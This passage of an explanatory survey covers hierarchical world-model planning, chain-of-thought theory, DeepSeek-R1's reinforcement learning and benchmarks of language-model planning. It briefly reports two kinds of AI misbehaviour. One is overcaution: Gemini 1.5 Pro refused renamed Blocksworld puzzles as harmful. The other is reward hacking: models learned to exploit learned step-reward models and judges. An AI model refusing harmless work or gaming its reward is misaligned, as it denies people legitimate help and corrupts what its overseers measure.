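The model's latent states each consist of 1,024 numbers, which is too many for the manager to choose one by one. Director therefore learns a short code for these states, made of eight variables with eight possible values each. The manager receives the task reward, plus a bonus for goals that lead to unfamiliar states. The worker is rewarded only for getting close to the current goal. Both policies learn from imagined rollouts, so Director plans in the background, as DreamerV3 does.

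The main test was a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The program controlled the robot's joints directly and saw only through a camera on the robot. It received no reward until the robot touched the goal, which it had to do within 3,000 steps. Director learned to solve all four mazes. DreamerV2, which has no hierarchy, solved only the smallest. A third program explored unfamiliar states one action at a time, and its robot often flipped over. In one maze, Director's manager first chose a coloured wall halfway through as its goal, and then the object with the reward, though no one had programmed it to use landmarks.

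Director still depends on some of its designers' choices. The interval is fixed at 8 steps, whereas an option can end whenever its sub-task is complete. Like DreamerV3, Director trains separately for each task, so it learns to choose sub-goals for one task's reward.

### Two levels on a real robot

More recent systems can plan towards a new goal without retraining. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by a team mainly from Meta and New York University, adds a second predictor to existing world models. One of these, V-JEPA 2-AC, was tested on a real robot arm. Each of the second predictor's predictions covers up to four seconds. Its input is a "macro-action", four numbers that summarise a whole stretch of movements, and a planner searches over these macro-actions instead of individual movements.

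The robot had one photograph of the finished task, and no one supplied the intermediate photographs that V-JEPA 2-AC had needed before. These are the success rates over 50 trials with each object and 35 with drawers:

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |

The one-level planner fails because it chooses every move to make the scene look more like the photograph. To deliver a cup, the hand must first fetch it, which can take the hand further from its position in the photograph. The upper level plans far enough ahead to find that this detour leads to the goal. Most of the remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth, and the researchers suspect that the coarse sub-goals sometimes leave out details the lower level needs.

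### When the extra level makes things worse

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tried a similar addition to LeWM, the small world model from the earlier planning tests, and at first it did harm. Both teams used PushT, the block-pushing task, with goals 25, 50 or 75 steps away:

| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, one level | 84% | 55% | 17% |
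| DINO-WM, two levels | 89% | 78% | 61% |
| LeWM, one level | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| LeWM, two levels | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| LeWM, two levels, restricted search | Not reported | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| LeWM, two levels, restricted search, fixed sub-goals | Not reported | 64.0% | 22.0% |

The main problem was the sub-goals from the upper level. When Caselli and colleagues instead gave the lower level real intermediate states from recorded runs as its sub-goals, it succeeded 73.3% of the time at 50 steps. For a plan of two large steps, the planner's macro-actions appeared to reach the goal almost perfectly, but the predicted state halfway there was far from the real one. This is model exploitation again, with macro-actions in place of single actions. The model had only learned about macro-actions that summarise real movements, but the planner could try any set of numbers.

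Restricting the search to macro-actions close to those in the training data fixed part of the problem. At 50 steps, choosing all the sub-goals once and sticking to them also helped. At 75 steps, this was worse than replanning, probably because a mistake in the first plan affected more steps. These figures somewhat overstate performance, since they are the best results from many settings tried for each planner.

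The two teams had nearly identical one-level results at 50 and 75 steps, but their two-level results differed greatly. Caselli and colleagues offer the larger model in the DINO-WM tests as an explanation. The Meta team had also limited its search to the range of macro-actions that occurred in training, which may have prevented some of the exploitation.

### Letting each level choose what to ignore

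In both of these systems, the two levels share one latent space, so the upper level has to plan in as much detail as the lower one. LeCun's proposal gives each level its own latent space. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, tested this with up to four levels, each predicting twice as far ahead per step as the one below.

In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the success rate rose from 18% with one planning level to 39% with two and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. The three-level planner also used less computation than the one-level planner. When its three levels shared a latent space, it succeeded a little over half as often.

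The upper levels had learned to keep less information about the robot's leg positions, because these change quickly and are hard to predict far ahead. The robot's place in the maze stayed easy to recover. This makes progress easier to measure, since a planner that compares every detail can measure a robot two corridors from the goal as no closer than one at the far end of the maze. When the researchers gave an ordinary one-level planner this more abstract measure of distance, taken from the three-level system, it reached 22%. The rest of the improvement required planning at several levels.

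The benefit depends on the task. On PushT, two levels did at least as well as one, but three did badly. The researchers think the likely cause is too little training data. PushT recordings are short for a three-level system, so in each pass through the data it learned from only 58% as many recorded steps as the one-level system. In the manipulation tasks, important and unimportant details change at similar speeds, and the upper levels did not learn to ignore much.

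The system had a more basic difficulty with videos of real robots. The background is the easiest thing to predict in such videos, so the system encoded the room and lost track of the robot, which made its plans useless. Zhang, Terver and colleagues had to add a second training goal, inferring the robot's action from two successive states. A second level then brought the planned movements closer to a human expert's, but no robot carried out the plans. The episode shows that a system that learns its own state descriptions needs some way to distinguish what matters from what is easy to predict.

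*Beyond a single latent space* (2026) also separates the two levels, for much the same reason. It adds that distances in a latent space with very many dimensions tend to become similar, so near and far states are hard to distinguish.

### Options inside a sequence model

Kobayashi and colleagues at Google looked for options in a network already trained on the task. They trained a sequence model to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents, which visited coloured locations in various orders. The recordings had no rewards or sub-goal labels. The agents either moved on a grid or controlled a simulated four-legged robot.

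The model's internal activity contained information about which location the agent was heading for. The team then froze the model and trained a second network to steer that activity. The second network learned to hold one setting for many steps and then switch, and the switches matched when the agent changed its target. Each setting therefore worked like an option, with a policy and a stopping rule, although no one had defined any options.

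New tasks required visiting longer sequences of locations in new orders, with a reward only at the end. The trained model, choosing one action at a time, had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of success, so ordinary reinforcement learning got almost no signal and failed. Reinforcement learning over the discovered options reached a high success rate. This approach failed when the researchers trained both networks together from the start, which suggests that the model has to learn to predict behaviour before there are good options to find.

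Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their setup was tightly controlled. The tasks were built from reusable pieces, and the recordings showed experts performing each piece. The agent also learned a policy for choosing options instead of planning with option models, so the experiment is a better test of discovering options than of planning with them.

### Sub-goals in words

Language models already break goals into sub-goals. A model asked how to make tea will list filling the kettle, boiling the water and so on, without being given a set of options for kitchens. It could probably write the ordered task list that Dreamer 4's designers supplied for Minecraft, because players have published so many guides. In programming, it can also carry out the steps it lists, because code and commands are text. For familiar tasks, learning from human writing may provide much of what option discovery is meant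 to provide.

A phrase such as "pick up the cup" names an option but doesn't supply its policy or stopping rule. To compare plans, a robot also needs to predict how likely the action is to work and what situation will result. Robot models that take instructions in words have learned some of these policies, with mixed results. The Meta team tested two of them, and the better one placed the cup in 68% of trials and the box in 36%. The team's own two-level planner reached 70% and 60% after training on about one seventy-seventh as much data, but it was given its goal as a photograph, which is more exact than a sentence. At 68% per step, a plan with five such steps would succeed about 15% of the time without retries.

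Some useful sub-goals can't be expressed in an ordinary sentence. In PushT, for example, the result depends on exactly where and at what angle the pusher touches the block, which a latent state can represent. Unfamiliar tasks are harder still, because people have not yet written down the right sub-goals for a new kind of machine or material. Sutton's demand that agents find their own abstractions at run time is most compelling for these tasks, though none of the experiments so far has met it outside simple, controlled settings.

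The two approaches are compatible. Zhang, Terver and colleagues suggest linking the top level of their hierarchy to language, so that a person could state a goal in words and the lower levels could work out the unstated details.

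## How do language models learn to reason?

Language models learn from human writing by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually follows in the text. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned this way from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code.

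In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the network is a policy. The procedure has no explicit lookahead. Even so, OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first of a series of models that work through hard problems at length before answering.

### Why a single pass is not enough

Suppose five numbered cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of swaps. A person would keep track by updating the order after each swap. A transformer that has to answer immediately must find the final order in one pass through its layers. Each layer processes the whole list at once, but the layers run one after another, so the number of layers limits how many steps the transformer can do in sequence. It can combine neighbouring swaps in parallel, which reduces 1,000 swaps to a single rearrangement in 10 rounds. A million swaps would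 take 20 rounds, but the number of layers is fixed.

A model can get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before its answer. Every token the model writes becomes part of the input to its next pass, so if it writes down the new order after each swap, the next pass has to apply only one more swap. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, explain that the number of layers limits how many serial steps a model can perform when it answers directly, and that writing out T steps first raises this limit to about T.

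Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of written steps. Here n is the length of the input:

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve (a class called TC⁰) |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, but still not whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another |
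| Proportional to n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading of the input |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

The cup problem belongs in the third row because five cups have only 120 possible orders, and a machine with 120 states can track them. The claims about what short chains can't do depend on standard but unproven assumptions about computation. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens.

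Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes out T steps can compute anything a logic circuit with T gates can, assuming the network stores every number with a fixed number of digits, as real hardware does. They also trained small transformers to compose rearrangements (the cup problem), repeatedly square a number, and work out the output of a logic circuit. The networks needed only a few layers when they used a chain of thought, but needed many layers or failed without one. If there is no limit on the number of steps, transformers match Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, according to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023).

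*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) treats the length of the chain of thought as a resource, alongside the number of layers and the precision of the arithmetic. But these theorems show only that suitable network weights exist, so a model still has to learn what to write in the chain.

### Learning from checked answers

In 2022, researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made language models more accurate. Others trained models on worked solutions, but these are expensive to produce, and a model that imitates them learns to solve problems only in the ways people do.

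Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the worked solutions with a program that checks answers. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its own chain of thought.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
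3. The training program compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. It adjusts the network to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimization, uses this formula for the third step:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of every token in the first and last answers and lowers the probability of every token in the other two. If only the first answer were right, its advantage would be about +1.73 and the others would each get about −0.58, so a rare success has more influence. If all four were right or all four wrong, every reward would equal the average and the model would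 learn nothing from the question.

Because all the tokens in an answer share one advantage, unnecessary steps in a correct solution get the same reinforcement as the step that solved the problem. The method relies on large numbers of answers to average this out. It also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.

The underlying principle is the policy gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The model tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to more reward more probable. The usual modern version also trains a value function, which for language models is a second network about as large as the first. DeepSeek's method drops that network and instead compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. It also has no world model or search tree.

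### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to DeepSeek-V3-Base without first showing it examples of how to reason. They prompted the model only to give a reasoning process followed by an answer. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. It scored 86.7% when it answered each problem 16 times and only its most common answer counted. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer during training, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. It increasingly checked its work, reconsidered earlier steps and tried other approaches, although the training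 did not directly reward any of these habits.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added thousands of readable examples, further training on written answers, and rewards for helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3 has the same base model but received mostly conventional training:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
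| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

The gains are largest where a program can check answers quickly. Guo and colleagues explain that they used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. R1 solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which appeared after its training, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

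The base model mattered a great deal. The team's early attempts with two smaller models did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. In a later experiment, a model with 32 billion parameters reached 47.0% on the 2024 exam through reinforcement learning. The same base model reached 72.6% through distillation, in which it learned to imitate solutions written by R1.

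### Why tree search did not help

Prompted by AlphaZero's success, the DeepSeek team tried combining a language model with Monte Carlo tree search. They had the model divide its answers into marked reasoning steps, used a value network to guide a search over those steps, and trained both the model and the value network on the solutions the search found. The search could improve answers when guided by a pre-trained value network. But the team couldn't get the model to keep improving through repeated search and training, the way AlphaZero had.

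Guo and colleagues found tree search hard to use with language models for two reasons. A chess position offers a few dozen legal moves, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every point, so the search tree grows far faster. Limiting the branches at each point made the search manageable, but the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value network was also hard to train, because it has to estimate whether a half-finished argument is likely to succeed. If its estimates are poor, the search follows bad paths and produces bad training data.

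The team also tried rewarding individual steps instead of final answers. This requires defining what counts as a step and reliably checking whether each one is correct. Automatic checks were often unsatisfactory, and people couldn't label enough steps by hand. When a learned model gave the rewards, the language model learned to score well without reasoning well. This is the same kind of failure as model exploitation, except that the flaw is in the reward model instead of the world model.

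Guo and colleagues caution that their failures do not prove these approaches unworkable. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds Monte Carlo tree search into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and makes the tree smaller by treating 256 tokens as one step. A solution of up to 16,384 tokens is then at most 64 steps deep. As with options, step length is a trade-off, and *DeepSearch* found that longer steps made the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct path.

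### New reasoning or existing reasoning?

R1-Zero's scores may have improved because it learned new ways to reason, or because it became more likely to use methods it already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

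Researchers compared base models with versions that had been through this kind of training, using mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart did. In a separate experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but reduced the share of problems solved in 256 attempts.

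Other evidence supported this. The base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. It also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although this test used only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes some existing reasoning paths more likely and can eliminate others. In contrast, a model distilled from R1, by training on its solutions, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

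Pass@k can give a misleading picture, as ten imaginary problems show. Suppose a base model solves each one with probability 0.02. After training, the model solves eight of them with probability 0.6 and never solves the other two:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 8 | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 73% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

When each model gets 80 or more attempts, the base model appears to reason better. Someone who needs one answer and can't check 256 would still much prefer the trained model. But the one-attempt score is also misleading, because it doesn't show that the trained model can no longer solve two of the problems.

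Lucky guesses could also account for some correct answers. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On one test, the base model had produced at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since code has to pass a whole set of tests.

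Whether a solution counts as "already in the base model" depends on how many attempts are realistic, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, which could in principle produce every brilliant game of Go, but no one would say it already knew how to play. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their argument relies on the base models finding correct solutions within 128 to 1,024 attempts.

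The opposing view is that longer and better organised reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can happen when the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks. The group-relative update suggests why this might work. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 600 groups of 16 answers contains a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. If practising on easier problems beforehand raises its success rate to 1 in 50, about 28% of groups contain a success. A long enough series of such stages could lead to solutions that the base model would practically never produce.

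Yue and colleagues' results don't rule this out. Raising the number of answers per question from 8 to 32 improved the trained model slightly, though the base model still overtook it. They left open whether much larger training runs would change the outcome. But coverage shrank as training continued, which suggests that more steps on the same problems aren't enough.

DeepSeek's results fit both views in part. Guo and colleagues write that the base model's pretraining data included a lot of reasoning, and that the model could already generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in that data contained answers by OpenAI's models, so the team repeated the training on a small mathematics model released before o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version. The improvement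 therefore didn't depend on copying a reasoning model, but the scores measure success on a single attempt, so they can't show whether the model became able to solve a wider range of problems.

### More computation per answer

A trained model can use more computation on a hard question by writing a longer chain of reasoning. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8% of the problems. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. However, R1 sometimes reasons at length about simple questions too.

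A language model can also write many answers, from which the system selects one. If a program can check the answers, it can find a single correct one among hundreds of failures. Otherwise, the system can use a model trained to judge them, or take the most common answer. Taking the most common answer works when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and its errors are scattered over many answers, the right answer will almost always be the most common one after enough attempts. But if half of its attempts make the same mistake, more attempts make the system more likely to select that mistake.

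On the 2024 AIME, voting raised R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of 64 attempts was right for 90.0% of the problems, so the vote missed some correct answers the model had found. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning training, a vote among 64 answers raised the score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Guo and colleagues say the difference arises because separate answers can't build on one another, whereas in a long chain the model can return to a mistake and correct it.

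### Learning when to plan

In ordinary reasoning models, any planning has to happen inside the chain of thought, and nothing controls when it happens or how far ahead it looks. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* that this wastes computation, because training often makes the chains much longer without reliably improving the answers. Their system, SR²AM, divides the work into three parts. A configurator decides at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue the current one or act directly. A planner writes down the current situation, a proposed action, the expected result, the next action and so on. An actor then handles the details, using tools to search the web, read pages and run code.

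The same language model does all three jobs in one chain of thought and also serves as the world model, predicting consequences in words. To teach it the format, Deng and colleagues used another language model to turn a DeepSeek model's reasoning into explicit plans. They then trained SR²AM with a version of the group-relative method.

The version with 30 billion parameters was competitive with systems of 685 billion to a trillion parameters across mathematics, science, data analysis and web research. It used 25.8% to 95.3% fewer reasoning tokens than competitive models of similar size. Reinforcement learning made its plans 22.8% longer on average but increased how often it planned by only 2 percentage points, so the model mainly learned to plan further ahead.

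The predicted results in these plans may still be wrong. The rewards depend on the final answer and the format, so training improves a prediction only if the prediction affects the answer. For web browsing, where outcomes are especially uncertain, the researchers limited the plans in the training examples to two steps. Other learned world models need the same precaution of short rollouts.

### An old principle with a new starting point

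R1-Zero was mainly a new training recipe, by the distinctions made at the start. The policy gradient was more than 30 years old, and the group average is a modest change to it. The main difference was that training started from a network pretrained on human text, which produced correct solutions often enough for trial and error to work. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct proof by chance, so it would have almost no successes to reinforce.

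The trained model behaves in some ways like a search program. It tries an approach, tests it, abandons it and tries another, all without a separate planner. It keeps no table of visits and isn't guaranteed to cover the alternatives, because the same network both proposes steps and controls when to backtrack. For problems with checkable answers, this produced large gains without the tree search that AlphaZero needed, which weakens the case that reasoning requires a dedicated planning algorithm.

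The case is weaker for tasks without a reliable checker. For these, DeepSeek relied on human-made examples and used reinforcement learning with learned judges only in the last 400 steps, because longer training taught the model to exploit the judge. A better learning rule wouldn't by itself solve that problem, since any method that maximises a faulty reward is pushed towards exploiting its faults.

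## How well do language models plan?

A language model can easily write a plausible plan for a wedding or a house move. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that such plans are hard to grade because readers tend to give them the benefit of the doubt. Planning researchers therefore prefer puzzles with explicit rules, where a program can carry out every step of a plan and check whether it reaches the goal.

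### A small planning problem

The most common test is Blocksworld. Suppose there are three blocks. C sits on A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A hand that holds one block at a time can do four things:

- pick up a block from the table, if the hand is empty and nothing is on the block
- put the block it is holding down on the table
- stack the block it is holding on another block that has nothing on it
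- unstack a block from another, if the hand is empty and nothing is on the block.

This plan works:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The order of the moves matters, even in a problem this small. If the planner puts B on C first, it buries A under two blocks. If it moves C to the table and then puts A on B, it has to take A off before it can move B. A planner that works on one part of the goal at a time, without looking ahead, therefore has to undo some of its work.

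Testers usually write the rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes actions by preconditions and effects, much as the 1970 robot planner did. Picking up A requires that A is on the table, nothing is on A, and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand is holding A and those three conditions are no longer true. A program called VAL runs a proposed plan one action at a time and rejects it if a precondition fails or the goal isn't true at the end.

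Blocksworld appears in many textbooks and papers, so a language model may have learned what its solutions look like. To test for this, researchers rename everything, for example by writing "attack" for "pick up" or using random strings of letters. The problem's structure stays the same, and a symbolic planner solves it just as easily because it doesn't use the meanings of names. A language model, though, can no longer use familiar words as a hint that blocks on top have to come off first. Renaming would probably slow people down too, so although a lower score on renamed problems shows that a model relies on familiar words, it doesn't show that the model can't reason at all.

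### From GPT-3 to o1

PlanBench, a set of planning tests that Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and others developed in 2022, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 1% of them, GPT-3.5 solved 6.1% and GPT-4 solved 34.3%. GPT-4's score fell to 4.3% when the names in the problems were misleading words and to 2% when they were random strings. After Valmeekam and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems, it still solved only about 20%. People did much better on the same kind of problem.

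*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) repeated the test a week after OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1. The best conventional model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but every conventional model solved less than 5% of those with misleading names. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt the renamed problems on the grounds that answering would be harmful.

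The early version of o1 did far better:

| Blocksworld problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|
| 3 to 5 blocks, ordinary names | 97.8% |
| 3 to 5 blocks, misleading names | 52.8% |
| 3 to 5 blocks, random strings | 37.3% |
| 6 to 20 blocks, ordinary names | 23.6% |

The larger problems needed plans of 20 to 40 steps, and most of those o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28. The model also had trouble recognising impossible problems. When the researchers added a contradictory condition to the goal, 27% of the time it correctly reported that there was no solution, and 54% of the time it wrote out a full but useless plan. Results were similar in Logistics, a test about delivering packages. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 94% of those problems with ordinary names and 52% with scrambled ones.

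Fast Downward, a symbolic planner, solved all 600 of the smaller problems under every naming scheme, taking about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer. On the ordinary problems, o1-preview averaged 40 seconds each and cost about $42 per 100 problems. In 2024, a reasoning model could plan, but it was slower, more expensive and less reliable than software that had existed for years.

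### Competing with symbolic planners

A year later the comparison was much closer, even though the problems were much harder. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. Other domains involved planetary rovers, elevators, delivery vehicles and Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools. The models were compared with LAMA, a well-established symbolic planner, which ran on a single processor core for up to 30 minutes per task.

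| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when random names replaced the ordinary ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer. In Blocksworld, Gemini solved more tasks with random names (28 of 45) than with ordinary ones (21), which suggests that each model's total includes a fair amount of luck. Gemini also wrote much longer chains of thought for the renamed tasks, so it seems to have used extra computation to make up for the clues in the ordinary names.

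The totals combine very different results across domains. In Spanner, where a worker collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at a gate, GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved 15. In Rovers, where several vehicles have to share the work of collecting samples and sending back data, GPT-5 solved 14 and LAMA solved 34. One likely explanation is that Spanner has a simple solution, picking up every spanner on the way to the gate. A language model can recognise such a solution and apply it to a task of any size, whereas LAMA has to search afresh each time.

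The systems also fail differently. LAMA returns nothing when it runs out of time or memory, whereas a language model returns a plan that doesn't work, and the user finds out only by checking it. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran every plan through VAL. They stress that the language models used far more computing power than LAMA, and they don't claim that such models can replace planners.

In a revised version of the paper, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa and colleagues report that a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245 of the 360 tasks, compared with 234 for Scorpion Maidu, a more recent symbolic planner than LAMA.

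A plan can also be valid but wasteful. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan. All of them work at Google DeepMind, so they were testing their own company's model. In their main Blocksworld tasks, the model has to retrieve blocks buried in separate towers and build a new tower from them. The shortest plan takes

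2 × (number of blocks covering the wanted ones) + 2 × (number of wanted blocks − 1)

actions, because it takes two actions to move any block and the bottom block of the new tower stays where it is. If there are three wanted blocks, with 4, 3 and 2 blocks on top of them, the answer is 2 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 22.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 wanted blocks, while LAMA began to fail or give longer plans at about 25. A planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved none of the tasks within its 60-second limit, which is tight for that kind of method. The researchers also restated the problems as abstract graphs, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini still found shortest plans, but it began to fail at around 90 wanted blocks and failed consistently after 150.

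The formula shows why these tasks suit a language model. The best plan is always to uncover each wanted block in turn and add it to the tower. Bohnet and colleagues then put two wanted blocks in each tower, so that this recipe no longer guaranteed the shortest plan. The model solved about 58% of the problems in both versions, but the share it solved with the fewest possible moves fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The paper describes the model as tracking the optimum almost perfectly, which is hard to reconcile with its finding the shortest plan for only 21% of the original problems. The results are better evidence that the model can follow a good recipe through many steps than that it can search for a new one.

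### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known case against reasoning models came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checkers Jumping: swap two groups of counters in a row by sliding them and jumping over one another.
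- River Crossing: ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river without ever leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, with versions that answer without long reasoning. The conventional versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi, this drop came at around eight disks, which need 255 moves. Near that point the reasoning models also started to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their token limit.

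Two further results looked especially damaging. When the researchers put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, performance didn't improve. The models also often failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually made its first mistake there at about the fourth move, although it could make around 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few solutions to imitate.

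Critics replied within days. Lawsen (2025) raised three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The first was that River Crossing with six or more pairs has no solution if the boat holds three people, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. The second was that a long list of moves can exceed a model's output limit, and that models sometimes cut a list short on purpose. The third was that several models could write a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. This last test was small, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the result shows that the models know the method but not that they can carry it out.

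Apple accepted the point about River Crossing and limited its analysis to five pairs or fewer. It also removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but rejected output limits as the cause of the collapse. Lawsen's own estimate is about ten tokens per move, so a 12-disk solution should fit within the models' 64,000-token limit, and they failed well before that. On ten-disk puzzles, which need 1,023 moves, the models typically made their first mistake within about the first 100.

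Small, steady errors could account for much of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability, however large the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves needed | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

With 99% accuracy per move, adding a few disks drops the score from good to almost nothing, even though the model is no worse at choosing any single move. Its first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average, which is roughly what Apple saw with ten disks. But a fixed error rate doesn't explain everything, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reliability depended on the size of the puzzle. It sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, despite getting past move 100 with ten. Apple also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and the collapse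 remained. Unlucky random choices therefore didn't cause it, although a model can make occasional mistakes without any randomness.

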